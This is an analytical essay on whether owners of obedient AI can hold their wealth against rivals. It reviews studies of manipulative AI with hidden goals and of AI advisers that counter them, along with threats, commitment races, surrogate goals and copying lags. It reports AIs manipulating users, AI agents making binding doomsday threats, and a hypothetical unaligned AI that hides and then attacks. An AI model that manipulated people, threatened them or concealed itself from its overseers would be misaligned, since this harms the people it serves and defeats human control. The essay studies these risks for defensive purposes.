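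Even a short-lived change of mind can have permanent effects if an owner acts on it. A donor who gave 20 pence doesn't get it back when her enthusiasm wears off. Similarly, an AI will follow a new instruction until its owner withdraws it, and she may be unable to withdraw it if the instruction was to hand control to somebody else.

### What strangers on the internet can't tell us about owners

The participants in these studies were paid volunteers. Most had little at stake in the questions they discussed, and none had an adviser. An owner deciding what to do with a fortune would presumably think harder, and she would have an AI adviser at least as capable as the AI trying to persuade her.

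A rival, however, could spend years on one owner rather than 14 minutes, or work through her friends. According to *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), a few exchanges are unlikely to change a strongly held view, so researchers may have to follow people through many interactions. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up only on isolated conversations, and they don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effects.

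Opinions are also an imperfect guide to what an owner would order. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. Participants who said they had learned a lot from a conversation usually supported a petition more afterward, but they were no more likely to sign it. A rival needs to change what the owner does, so the studies of attitudes could exaggerate or understate the danger.

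### Warnings and advisers

The easiest defense is to warn people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present evidence selectively. The warning reduced the AI's effect on their opinions by about 48%, so about half of the effect remained. Telling participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference. The paper has not yet passed peer review.

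A second AI can advise the owner during a conversation with a manipulative one. In Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues' *LLM Wardens* (2026), 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, after talking to an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. For example, an AI broker might push a worse fund because it paid a higher fee. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time. When a second AI read the conversation and sent the participant private advice, the rate fell to 30.4%, even though the adviser was a weaker model than the manipulator.

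The adviser also raised false alarms. When the first AI had no hidden goal, participants with an adviser were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice than those without one. In the investment task, the adviser sometimes treated an honest interest in high expected returns as a sign of manipulation. An owner who turned down one good investment in twelve for this reason would earn a lower return, on average, each time she reinvested, though only slightly lower if the next-best investment was nearly as good.

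People may not need to notice manipulation to resist it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 150 participants an animated dog that warned them whenever it detected a manipulative message. Participants with the dog followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for those without it. Yet 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves. Making people write a response to each warning didn't clearly help.

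All these defenses leave a rival with a good chance of success on each attempt, which is a serious problem if one success is enough. A much better adviser might protect the owner more than these defenses do, but an adviser the owner relies on also becomes a target. Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that an adviser has to judge which information to discard as well as persuade the user. A rival who fools the adviser may find the owner easier to persuade. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that in an experiment with 480 participants in Japan, people tended to follow when an AI in the conversation appeared to change its mind.

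### Isolation and slow decisions

An owner could avoid most of these attacks by letting others reach her only through her own AI. In Greenblatt's extreme version, she lives in a bunker and strictly limits which ideas reach her. She would be hard to manipulate, but it would also be hard to correct her mistakes, and she would struggle to make agreements with other owners. If one of her ends is to work out what is worth doing, she would also lose much of what she needs to work it out. Her AI would have enormous influence over her opinions, even if it used that influence only to protect her.

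A milder version is to slow conversations down. Limiting messages to human length and speed removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. But an AI that persuades only as well as an elite debater is still very persuasive, and it can talk to millions of people at once.

She could also delay changes to her instructions. If the effect of a conversation mostly fades within a year, a one-year wait before each change takes effect gives her time to reconsider. The rival can keep talking to her in the meantime, so the delay works best together with an adviser. The delay also makes her slower to correct mistaken instructions.

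The delay is less of a burden than it sounds while she is still accumulating wealth. Her AI can move money between investments in seconds, because a new investment doesn't require a new instruction. Only a change in what the money is ultimately for, or in who controls it, has to wait. The delay becomes more of a burden when she starts spending her wealth and has many such decisions to make.

Requiring several people to approve a change has a similar drawback. If a rival has a 30% chance of fooling each of three trustees, and the three are independent, he has only a 2.7% chance of fooling them all into approving a harmful change. But if all three must agree, he can block a change the owner needs by fooling just one, and his chance of fooling at least one is 66%. Trustees who read the same news and use the same AI adviser are also not independent, so one good lie might fool them all.

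### Fixing the goal early

The most complete defense is for the owner to write down her final goal now and forbid her AI to accept any changes, so that later persuasion can't redirect the AI. But this gives up the main attraction of the copying plan, which lets people compete before they know what they want. If the goal turns out to be badly worded or wrong, she is stuck with it. A rival would also concentrate on manipulating her before she fixes the goal, when she knows least.

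The owner could partly protect herself against manipulation with a rule that her AI must never hand control of her fortune to a rival. This would block the most damaging orders, but the AI would still follow nearly all others. A clever rival might look for a permitted order with the same effect, such as one to make a series of loans that she can never call in.

Another compromise is to fix how the owner will decide rather than what she will decide. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai understood him to mean roughly that the AI would do what a hypothetical person would approve of after deliberating in a way the owner prefers. If she repeated a rival's slogan today, it would have little effect on the AI's actions unless the slogan survived that deliberation. But the AI learns from her how she wants to deliberate, so a rival could try to influence that preference instead. Christiano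 also conceded that reflection could go wrong without any rival, for instance if her reflecting self turned out to be selfish and opposed to what she values now.

### Machines and managers can be fooled too

People can still manipulate a rival that has a fixed goal. Someone with access to its software could rewrite the goal, and even without access they could lie to it about the world. A growth maximizer that believes a false report about a copper mine will waste its money just as a person would.

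Current AI models are fairly easy to steer by conversation alone. When Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the human participants with AI models in 14 simulated scenarios, the manipulating AI achieved its hidden goal 34.7% of the time, or 12.3% with an adviser present. In these tests the manipulating AI was more capable than its target, so an equally capable target might resist better. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), persuasion changed some AI agents' stated opinions on a controversial claim, and many of these changes lasted through eight unrelated exchanges. Other agents' opinions changed as often without any special tactics.

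These results make it less plausible that the first growth maximizers will have perfectly stable goals, because their builders may start from similar models. But their operators have a remedy that human owners lack. They can keep a clean copy of the software, compare the running version with it, and restore the clean copy if something has changed.

Lies about facts don't put human-centered owners at a special disadvantage, since both sides' AIs have to guard against them. An owner who believes a false report about a mine usually loses the price of the mine. If someone changes the owner's goals, the loss is much larger, because everything the owner earns afterwards goes to the wrong end. So human-centered owners are at a special disadvantage only when manipulation changes their goals, and only against rivals whose goals really are fixed.

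Few rivals would want only growth at first. A company that pursues growth has managers, directors and shareholders, and a persuasive AI could talk them into paying larger dividends or funding a hospital. They might be easier to persuade than a philanthropist with firm convictions, since many of them presumably want growth only for the money. Owners with human ends also have persuasive AI, and could use it on these people if their scruples allowed it. The company becomes safe from this only when nobody inside it can change its purpose, which also means that nobody can correct its mistakes.

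### A test with an adviser and a year to run

No published experiment has yet combined a determined manipulator, a loyal adviser and a long enough period. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset comes closest on duration, following 770 Italian adults through four rounds of persuasive conversations with AI. It could help show whether effects build up over repeated contact, but its participants weren't defending anything valuable.

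In a better test, each participant would receive a real sum of money and an AI that invests it for a year, following the participant's instructions about which causes the money should eventually support. A second AI would spend the year trying to get the participant to redirect the money. Some participants would have no protection, and others would have an adviser, a waiting period or a trustee who has to approve changes. The researchers would record how much money the second AI had captured each month, how much of it the participants took back, and how many good proposals they rejected. Manipulation would be a modest one-off loss if the captured share levelled off at a few percent, but a compounding loss if the share kept rising even with the best protection.

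At the end, the researchers would show everyone what the second AI had done and ask whether they wanted to reverse any of their decisions. Changes that people still endorsed would count as persuasion and the rest as manipulation. Some accounts should belong to AI agents that have fixed goals and no human owner, and that face the same manipulator. If those agents lost as much money as the well-advised people did, the supposed advantage of a fixed goal would be small.

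## Threats against what owners care about

A threat is a promise to do harm unless the other side yields. It differs from the risky ventures that reckless rivals pursue because the threatener gains nothing from the harm itself and hopes never to do it. An obedient AI will make a threat if its owner tells it to.

### How one percent can claim half

John Nash developed a standard theory of how two parties divide something when both gain by agreeing. Each side has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. In Nash's solution, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over these points.

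Suppose X, an owner with human ends, and Y, her rival, divide one unit of resources, and each values a share in proportion to its size. If X gets x and the disagreement payoffs are d_X and d_Y, the product is (x − d_X)(1 − x − d_Y). It is largest when the two gains are equal, so X gets

x = (1 + d_X − d_Y) / 2

In Christiano's 99-to-1 example, if both sides keep what they have when talks fail, X gets (1 + 0.99 − 0.01)/2, or 99%. If Y can credibly threaten to destroy everything unless they agree, both disagreement payoffs fall to zero and each side gets 50%, so Y raises his share from 1% to 50% without producing anything.

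Y also gains from a smaller threat. If he can destroy a tenth of X's holdings and keep his own, X gets 94% and Y gets 6%. But X gains very little by threatening Y in return. If she can destroy everything he has, his disagreement payoff falls from 0.01 to zero, and her share rises by half a percentage point. If Y has already threatened to destroy everything, the same threat from X changes nothing, because both disagreement payoffs are already zero.

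The formula may also overstate X's share. It treats every percentage point as equally valuable, but people usually care most about the first few, which keep them alive. If the value of resources to X rises with the square root of her share, while Y still values every point equally, the threat to destroy everything leaves her with a third instead of half.

Small owners can make this threat whatever they value. A few philanthropists could use it against a large growth maximizer if their scruples allowed. Human ends are a special weakness when Y threatens something X finds worse than having nothing, such as creating huge numbers of suffering digital minds. If she considers this twice as bad as losing all her resources, her disagreement payoff falls to −0.99, and the formula leaves her with nothing. A growth maximizer doesn't have this weakness, because no outcome is worse for it than having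 no resources.

### Would anyone carry it out?

If X refuses to pay, Y must either destroy everything, including his own 1%, or keep what he has. He would rather keep it, and so would a growth maximizer. X can work this out and ignore the threat.

Y can get around this by binding himself in advance, for example by handing the weapon to an automatic system he can't switch off. Suppose he demands half of everything. He gets 50% if X yields and loses his 1% if she refuses, so the gamble is worth taking if he expects her to yield more than 2% of the time. If X made the same threat to get Y's 1%, she would risk 99% to gain 1%, so he would have to yield more than 99% of the time. She can copy the weapon and the automatic system, but copying the threat would be foolish because she has so much more to lose.

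X may also give in without being sure that Y means it. Giving up 49 of her 99 points makes sense if she thinks the chance of destruction is above about 50%. If Y demands only one point, a chance of about 1% is enough. A rival whose threats are barely believable might therefore win small concessions, and if he can do so every year, the loss compounds.

No small nuclear power has obtained anything close to half the wealth of the countries it can threaten, which is some evidence that the formula exaggerates. But the leaders of small nuclear powers want to live, can't destroy everything, and have no reliable way to commit themselves to carrying out a threat. AI might provide a way to make such commitments. In its 2026 research agenda on bargaining, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound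 to instructions others can inspect.

An obedient AI is poorly suited to carrying out a threat automatically as long as its owner can still call off the attack. To make the threat believable, the owner has to give up control of the AI. A system that somebody set up and left running has an advantage here, because nobody can lose their nerve and stop it.

### Races to commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers what happens when both sides can make binding commitments. He describes agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more.

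His standard case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out her steering wheel wins, provided the other driver sees her do it and can still steer. Similarly, a potential victim can protect herself by committing never to give in, but only if the threatener learns of this before he commits to his threat. So each side has a reason to commit early, when it knows least about the other.

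Two early commitments can be incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, before either can verify what the other has done. They could agree that a demand lapses if it conflicts with the other side's, but each might fear that its rival would exploit this by demanding more.

Even purely defensive commitments can lead to war. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts demanding more than Nash's solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different standard rule for dividing gains. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

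Kokotajlo isn't certain this is a big problem. He concedes threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but thinks AIs could make more devastating commitments, be harder to retaliate against, and care less about their reputations. His argument is also weaker for owners who care how an offer came about. People often reject an insulting offer even when refusing costs them money, and an obedient AI could refuse just as stubbornly on its owner's behalf. A rival who knows this has less reason to threaten that owner.

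### Mohseni's model of bargaining with AI

*Human-AI mutualism* is the hope that humans and AI will keep needing each other and both benefit. Aydin Mohseni examines it in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, mostly for AI with its own goals. He distinguishes the disagreement point from the no-interaction baseline, which is what each side would have without the other (for humans, life before AI).

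Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. That can be less than humans would have had if AI had never existed, so even a peaceful and efficient agreement with AI could leave them worse off. An AI could lower humans' disagreement point by threatening them, but also by outbidding them for land and energy.

In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources, and humans have two sources of leverage. The first is the AI's dependence on them, 1 − θ, where θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI can produce without human help. The second is γ, the damage humans can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

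The main theorem follows from comparing the AI's options. Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans:

1. If it gives humans a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − x of its full output.
2. If bargaining fails, it works alone and suffers the damage, which leaves it with θ − γ.
3. It therefore prefers an agreement only if 1 − x > θ − γ, which means x < (1 − θ) + γ.

If humans need a share x_h to be as well off as before AI, the AI will accept an agreement that leaves them better off only if

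x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

For example, suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. Under Mohseni's formula for human welfare, x_h is then 10%. If the AI can produce 95% of its output alone and humans could destroy 2%, their leverage is 7%, which is below x_h. If they could destroy 6%, their leverage would be 11%, and a good agreement would be possible as long as 11% also covered what their work requires. Once the AI can do everything alone, their leverage drops to 6%, which is again below x_h.

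Because γ is relative to the AI's potential output, it shrinks if the AI grows and human weapons don't improve. After a tenfold increase in potential output, damage that used to be 6% of it is 0.6%. But Mohseni assumes, and doesn't prove with the model, that AI will become more independent and harder to damage as it becomes more capable.

Having enough leverage makes a good agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, humans get either what they would get without a deal or the minimum that keeps them working, whichever is higher. They could also lose out over time, because a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Humans might therefore halt AI development even if both sides would gain from continuing. A binding promise from the AI, made while humans could still halt development, would solve this problem,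 so the ability to commit can prevent conflict as well as make threats credible.

When AI remains a tool, Mohseni replaces it in the model with the people who control it, and the AI's care for humans with their care for everyone else. The theorem then describes people without capital facing the owner of an automated industry fairly well. They can't gain much by striking, and any damage they could do shrinks relative to his wealth. (Competition among human groups can weaken their leverage further.)

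This is less worrying when the two owners have equally capable AI. A human-centered owner's ability to damage her rival grows with her own technology, so γ needn't shrink. But a rival who only wants growth is still much like the uncaring AI in the theorem.

### Refusing, retaliating and disarming

The simplest reply to a threat is a policy of never giving in. Y's demand for half of everything is a bad gamble if he is at least 98% sure that X will refuse. X could therefore instruct her AI never to give in, and she could let everyone inspect the instruction. But a human owner may panic when she sees the weapon, and an obedient AI will give in if she orders it to. To make her refusal convincing, X has to give up the power to change the instruction, just as Y has to give up the power to call off his attack.

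The policy also does not stop a rival who has already committed, or who wants everything destroyed anyway. If Y misjudges the rival, both lose everything.

As a softer policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has suggested accepting unfair demands just rarely enough that making them isn't worthwhile. If Y's fair share is 1% and he demands 50%, X accepts slightly less than 2% of the time, so Y expects slightly less than the 1% he would have got by asking for his fair share. This works well when a refusal only loses one deal, but it is dangerous when a refusal would destroy everything. If Y sincerely thinks his fair share is 1.1% and demands that much, X has to refuse at least 9% of the time, so a disagreement over a tenth of a percentage point creates at least a 9% risk of ruin.

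Retaliation is more useful against limited threats. A rival who can destroy a tenth of X's holdings without losing any of his own risks nothing by threatening to do it. But if X will certainly take his 1% in retaliation, demanding five extra percentage points is worthwhile only if he expects her to yield more than about 17% of the time. Retaliation can't deter someone who has already bound himself to destroy everything, since nothing would be left for X to take.

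X could also make her property harder to destroy by dispersing it, building shelters and inspecting her rivals for weapons. In Nash's formula, each percentage point of her holdings that she makes safe is worth about half a percentage point of all resources to her, so she can justify devoting a lot of resources to defense. Unlike refusing to give in to threats, defense protects her even if her rival is reckless or mistaken.

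However, Mohseni recommends that humans keep their ability to harm AI, because it is the only leverage they have once AI no longer needs them. The same ability lets a small owner extort a large rival. Removing every means of destruction would protect X's fortune, but it would also take away the last leverage from people who own almost nothing. If she cares about those people, she would have to protect them another way, such as by giving them property.

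The parties could also agree to a bargaining rule that rewards threats less. Diffractor looks for such rules in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* and treats the problem as open. A rule like this would help owners who already want to settle fairly, but Y would give up most of his gains by accepting it.

### Making threats less destructive

Another approach is to accept that people will make threats and try to make those threats harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year. An owner gives her AI a surrogate goal, an extra aim whose only purpose is to attract threats. For instance, the AI might be designed to avoid the creation of a particular kind of blue cube as strongly as the destruction of a city. A rival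 could then threaten to build the cube instead, and nobody would die if the rival carried out the threat.

For this to work, the AI has to give in to a threat to build a cube as often as it would to an equivalent threat against a city. If it gave in less often, the rival would go back to threatening the city, and if it gave in more often, the owner would be easier to exploit than before. The rival also needs a small reason to prefer the cube threat, such as its being cheaper to carry out.

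*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) develops a more general version for people who send representatives to bargain for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off, however the representatives would otherwise have played. The parties can accept such a change without agreeing on what is fair or who would have won.

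Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on the game of Chicken. Both players can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which would give Player 1 a payoff of 8 and her a payoff of 0, but she never does because swerving is always better for her. The table shows Player 1's payoff first.

| What the players choose | Original game | With the agreement |
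|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The agreement works as follows:

1. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. Both have bound themselves to act on the result.
2. Unless both wrote "dare", Player 2 concedes. Player 1 receives 8 and pays her 3, 4 or 5, depending on what they wrote.
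3. If both wrote "dare", they hold a lottery. They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each of them −2 on average.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so daring is as attractive relative to swerving as it was before, and the players have no new reason to be more aggressive. They can't just cancel the crash, because daring would then be safer and both would do it more often.

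The example requires binding agreements and payments between the players. It also assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The last assumption could fail if people bargain harder when the worst outcome is less frightening. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that if outsiders can bet on the result, such agreements exist in nearly every game that isn't constant-sum.

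The Center on Long-Term Risk applies the idea to two AIs, A and B, negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands 50%. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could keep its demand but add a clause committing it to fight for control without the device if the demands clash and the other side has the same clause.

Each side still has to want the clause. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls this kind of arrangement renegotiation and gives conditions under which both sides would choose it. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that these conditions require each side to be able to verify what the other would have done under different commitments. Each side must also expect that a rival who rejects the clause won't bargain harder against those who accept it.

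Owners could accidentally rule out such agreements. Suppose an owner forbids her AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible defense against manipulation. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. She could add an exception for this case in advance, but a manipulator might try to exploit it.

Even a perfect agreement of this kind wouldn't restore X's 99%. Safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage when bargaining fails, but they are designed to leave each side's bargaining power unchanged. If Y's threat would have won him half of everything, he can still expect about half. To protect her share, X still needs to refuse to give in to threats or defend against them.

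### Testing how much threats can extract

Engineers and military analysts could estimate how much of everyone else's property an owner with 1% of the world's resources could destroy, and whether better technology is raising or lowering that figure. If he could destroy only 2%, Nash's formula implies that X would lose about one percentage point. The analysts should estimate harm to people separately, because an owner may care much more about a city than about its market value.

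Experiments could test whether owners would give in to such threats. Researchers could give pairs of people real money, with 99% going to one and 1% to the other, and have AI agents bargain for them. The agent with 1% could commit to destroying all the money if the other side refused a demand. In some rounds, the agent with 99% could first commit to refusing. In others, the threat would be to cancel a donation to a charity chosen by the person with 99%, to test whether caring about others makes people easier to extort.

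If the smaller side usually ended up with about 1%, refusal would be working, while a result near 50% would support Nash's formula. The researchers would also have to count how often the money was destroyed, since refusing could protect X's share in most rounds and still be a bad policy if it ruins everybody in the rest. Repeating the game would show whether one payment leads to further demands.

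The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Researchers could extend these tests to models advising an owner who has just received a threat and check whether the advice changes when she says she has only a minute to decide.

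## Being first, and assets that cannot be copied

A threat works better for whoever commits to it first, and many peaceful advantages also go to the first to arrive. In Hex, for example, the first player can always win even though both players have the same moves. If competition over the long-run future also favors whoever moves first, an owner whose AI can copy any plan may still lose by copying it too late.

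Owners with human ends could also be first, so the advantage of being first doesn't automatically favor growth maximizers. If 99 of 100 equally capable groups have human ends, one of those 99 will probably win even a race for a single prize.

The rival gains only if he is regularly first, and he might be, because a human-centered owner may take time to test a new system for safety, ask whom a plan would hurt, or think about what she wants. If she can still copy the rival successfully after a week's delay, she loses about a week's profit, but if she can't, she may lose the whole prize.

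### What a late copy is worth

| Asset | Does a late copy work? | What a latecomer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, if others will sell what she needs | Earn or borrow it |
| Methods and software | Usually, after a delay | Reinvent, license or imitate them |
| Mines and building sites | Only if similar sites remain | Use a worse site or buy a good one |
| Patents and other legal monopolies | Not until they expire | Invent a way around them |
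| Secrets | Only if she discovers them too | Search, and defend against surprises |
| Chip supply | Not while the factories are fully booked | Outbid others or build a factory |
| User networks | Poorly, because users stay where other users are | Pay people to switch |
| Unclaimed territory | No, if the first arrival can defend it | Go somewhere else |

Even money can't always buy the assets an owner needs. In a discussion of whether one AI company could outgrow the world, a participant argued that a company with far better AI than anyone else would sell its second-best technology and keep the best. If it wanted the stars for itself, it wouldn't sell others the technology to reach them at any price.

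An exclusive asset may stop mattering as the economy grows. Suppose a company owns the only mine for some metal and earns 1% of the world's income from it. If the world economy grows a hundredfold and the mine's profits don't grow, the company's share falls to 0.01%. The advantage lasts if the metal's price rises with the economy, or if the company uses its early profits to claim the next scarce asset before anyone else.

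The most dangerous secret is a planned attack. A commenter on Christiano's essay imagined an unaligned AI that holds 1% of the world's resources, hides its existence, and then kills almost everyone in a single strike. Humans could use their much greater force to destroy the AI first, but only if they knew about it. Strategy-stealing doesn't require people to see the AI's plan, but they can hardly plan to destroy a rival they haven't found. Their closest equivalent is probably to search for hidden rivals and build defenses in advance, and with 99% of the resources they could do a lot of both.

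### What a four-month lag costs

The copying lag is the time between a rival's first use of a technology and an effective copy. Suppose two owners are equally rich when one finds a technology that makes wealth grow by 30% a year. The other's wealth stands still until she copies the technology four months later. By then the leader is 1.3^(1/3), or about 1.1, times as rich. Both grow equally fast from then on, so the ratio never changes.

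In general, if the lag is L and resources double every D months, the leader's advantage is

2^(L/D)

The table shows what a four-month lag does at different speeds of growth.

| Time for resources to double | Leader's advantage | Share of a leader who started with half | Share of a leader who started with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 months (30% a year) | 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 4 months | 2 to 1 | 67% | 2% |
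| 1 month | 16 to 1 | 94% | 14% |
| 1 week | about 170,000 to 1 | almost 100% | 99.9% |

The loss is one-off in every row, but it can still be ruinous. In Christiano's 99-to-1 example, a rival who was four months early just once would take 14% of everything with monthly doubling and nearly all of it with weekly doubling.

According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), AI labor and physical infrastructure could plausibly double in weeks at the limits of technology. Such growth couldn't last long on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Thirty doublings multiply resources about a billionfold, so an economy that doubled every week would go from using all of Earth's sunlight to nearly all of the Sun's output in about seven months.

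When the leader runs out of room to grow, the follower can catch up. So a lead in technology eventually disappears, unless the leader has used it to claim something others can't copy.

### When a lead widens

A lead widens if larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought models this with

Y(t) = Y_0 / (1 − k Y_0 t)

where Y_0 is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, because it can turn its output into AI and robots that produce still more output. If a leader starts with 60% of the world economy and a follower with 40%, the leader is six times as large as the follower by the time it has grown tenfold. After it has grown a hundredfold, it is 51 times as large, while the follower has only about tripled. (The formula eventually reaches infinity, so it can describe only the period before growth meets physical limits.)

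This kind of growth would help the human side in Christiano's example, since people start with 99%. But they would have to trade with each other, because the advantage depends on the size of the trading group. Forethought points out that the United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, would fall behind if the other three-quarters formed a trading bloc. To avoid this, it would first need to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

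Forethought's main doubt is about copying, because the leader has to discover each technology while followers can imitate it. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Customers can train their own models on a leading model's answers, and competitors can take robots apart to copy them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by helping foreigners build advanced machines in their own countries. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

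A critic expected copying to become harder once AI does all the research. No human employee would then know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit, and the leader's AI would be better at keeping hackers out. If so, rivals would take longer to copy the leader just when growth was fastest, and each extra month of delay would hurt them much more than it does now.

The same calculation applies to a single company. Forethought imagines one that has the only frontier AI for a limited time and uses it to acquire $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's machines can double their number every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months. If they take a year to double, which is closer to Forethought's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it has only $1.7 trillion after the same nine months, when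 its monopoly ends. Forethought later added that the company might have AI much better than human-level by then, which would make monthly doubling more plausible.

### How long copies take now

Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, give a partial measure of how long copying takes today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

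AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on cyber tasks in July 2026. The best open model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, a US government testing center, also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

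Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports slightly longer lags in more recent figures. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A month earlier, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. These tests measure different skills, so they don't show that the overall gap is growing. With a seven-month lead, the leader has 1.2 times the follower's resources if resources grow 30% a year, and 3.4 times if they double every four months.

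The true lag of open models could be longer. One comparison of public and private tests suggested that the public ones understate the gap by almost half, although poor hosting of open models may have exaggerated it on the private ones. Companies may also use their best models internally before releasing them. The lag stays short only while some developers choose to publish competitive models.

Even a very short lag can matter if the first user can do damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users, so an attacker only had to build an attack before the update arrived.

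The largest computing sites cannot be copied the way a model can, because each one needs land, a power connection and a large supply of chips. If one owner has ten times as much computing power as another, the second can run only a tenth as many copies of the first's model, even if she gets it for free. She would therefore get about a tenth as much work from an equally clever AI.

A short lead in software can also turn into a long lead in computing power. Forethought describes a company that pulls ahead and then buys most of the world's AI chips, which it can afford because its demonstrations attract more investors or its better software earns more from each chip. Others might copy the software within months but find few chips left to run it on.

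### Hanson's wildfire

Space is the largest unclaimed territory, and so the clearest test of whether being first is decisive. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled colonists who land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" toward other stars. He assumed that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so it goes to whoever gets there first. His argument runs as follows:

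1. Suppose colonists at the frontier can increase their numbers while keeping pace with it.
2. Some of them could then accept slower population growth in return for faster travel, for instance by leaving each star earlier.
3. They pull ahead, and their descendants become the new frontier.
4. This continues until frontier colonists have no growth left to give up. On average, only one of all the seeds that a colony launches survives to found another colony.

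At that point, colonies use up everything they have to stay at the front. Suppose only one plain seed in a trillion survives the journey. A tougher seed that suffers damage at half the rate would survive one time in a million, so a colony would use up to a million times as many resources to make one.

Most colonists eventually fall behind the frontier, but they inherit their ancestors' preferences and try to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth, but resources that take a long time to exploit, such as much of a star's light or mass, might survive.

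Those leftovers would be valuable to an owner with human ends. Hanson notes that a slower wave of colonists with other preferences could follow the first, although he doesn't model it. If it travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. A patient owner could arrive second and still gain a great deal, provided the first wave had moved on and left no defenses behind.

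Hanson's result depends on a long series of short hops, with colonists free to try different strategies at each one. In March 1998, Wei Dai asked him whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model. In Hanson (2008), colonists' behavior depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

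Colonization may also involve few hops. *Relativistic Colonization* summarizes a calculation by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system contains enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If most galaxies were a single flight from home, selection would have little time to favor faster colonists. However, the essay describes stepwise expansion, which is closer to Hanson's picture, as more efficient and more plausible.

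### Two owners and one new galaxy

Dai's galaxy contest, in which two owners with half a galaxy each spend from it to win a share of a second, is a simpler way to see what a rival gains by burning everything. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

0.5 − a + a / (a + b)

This is highest when a = √b − b, which is why two owners who both choose their spending this way spend 0.25 each.

If B has locust-like values and spends his entire 0.5, A's best reply is to spend √0.5 − 0.5, or about 0.21, and B takes 71% of the new galaxy.

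| What happens | A spends | B spends | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree not to race | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each spends what is best for itself | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B spends everything and A replies | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| B spends everything and A copies him | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

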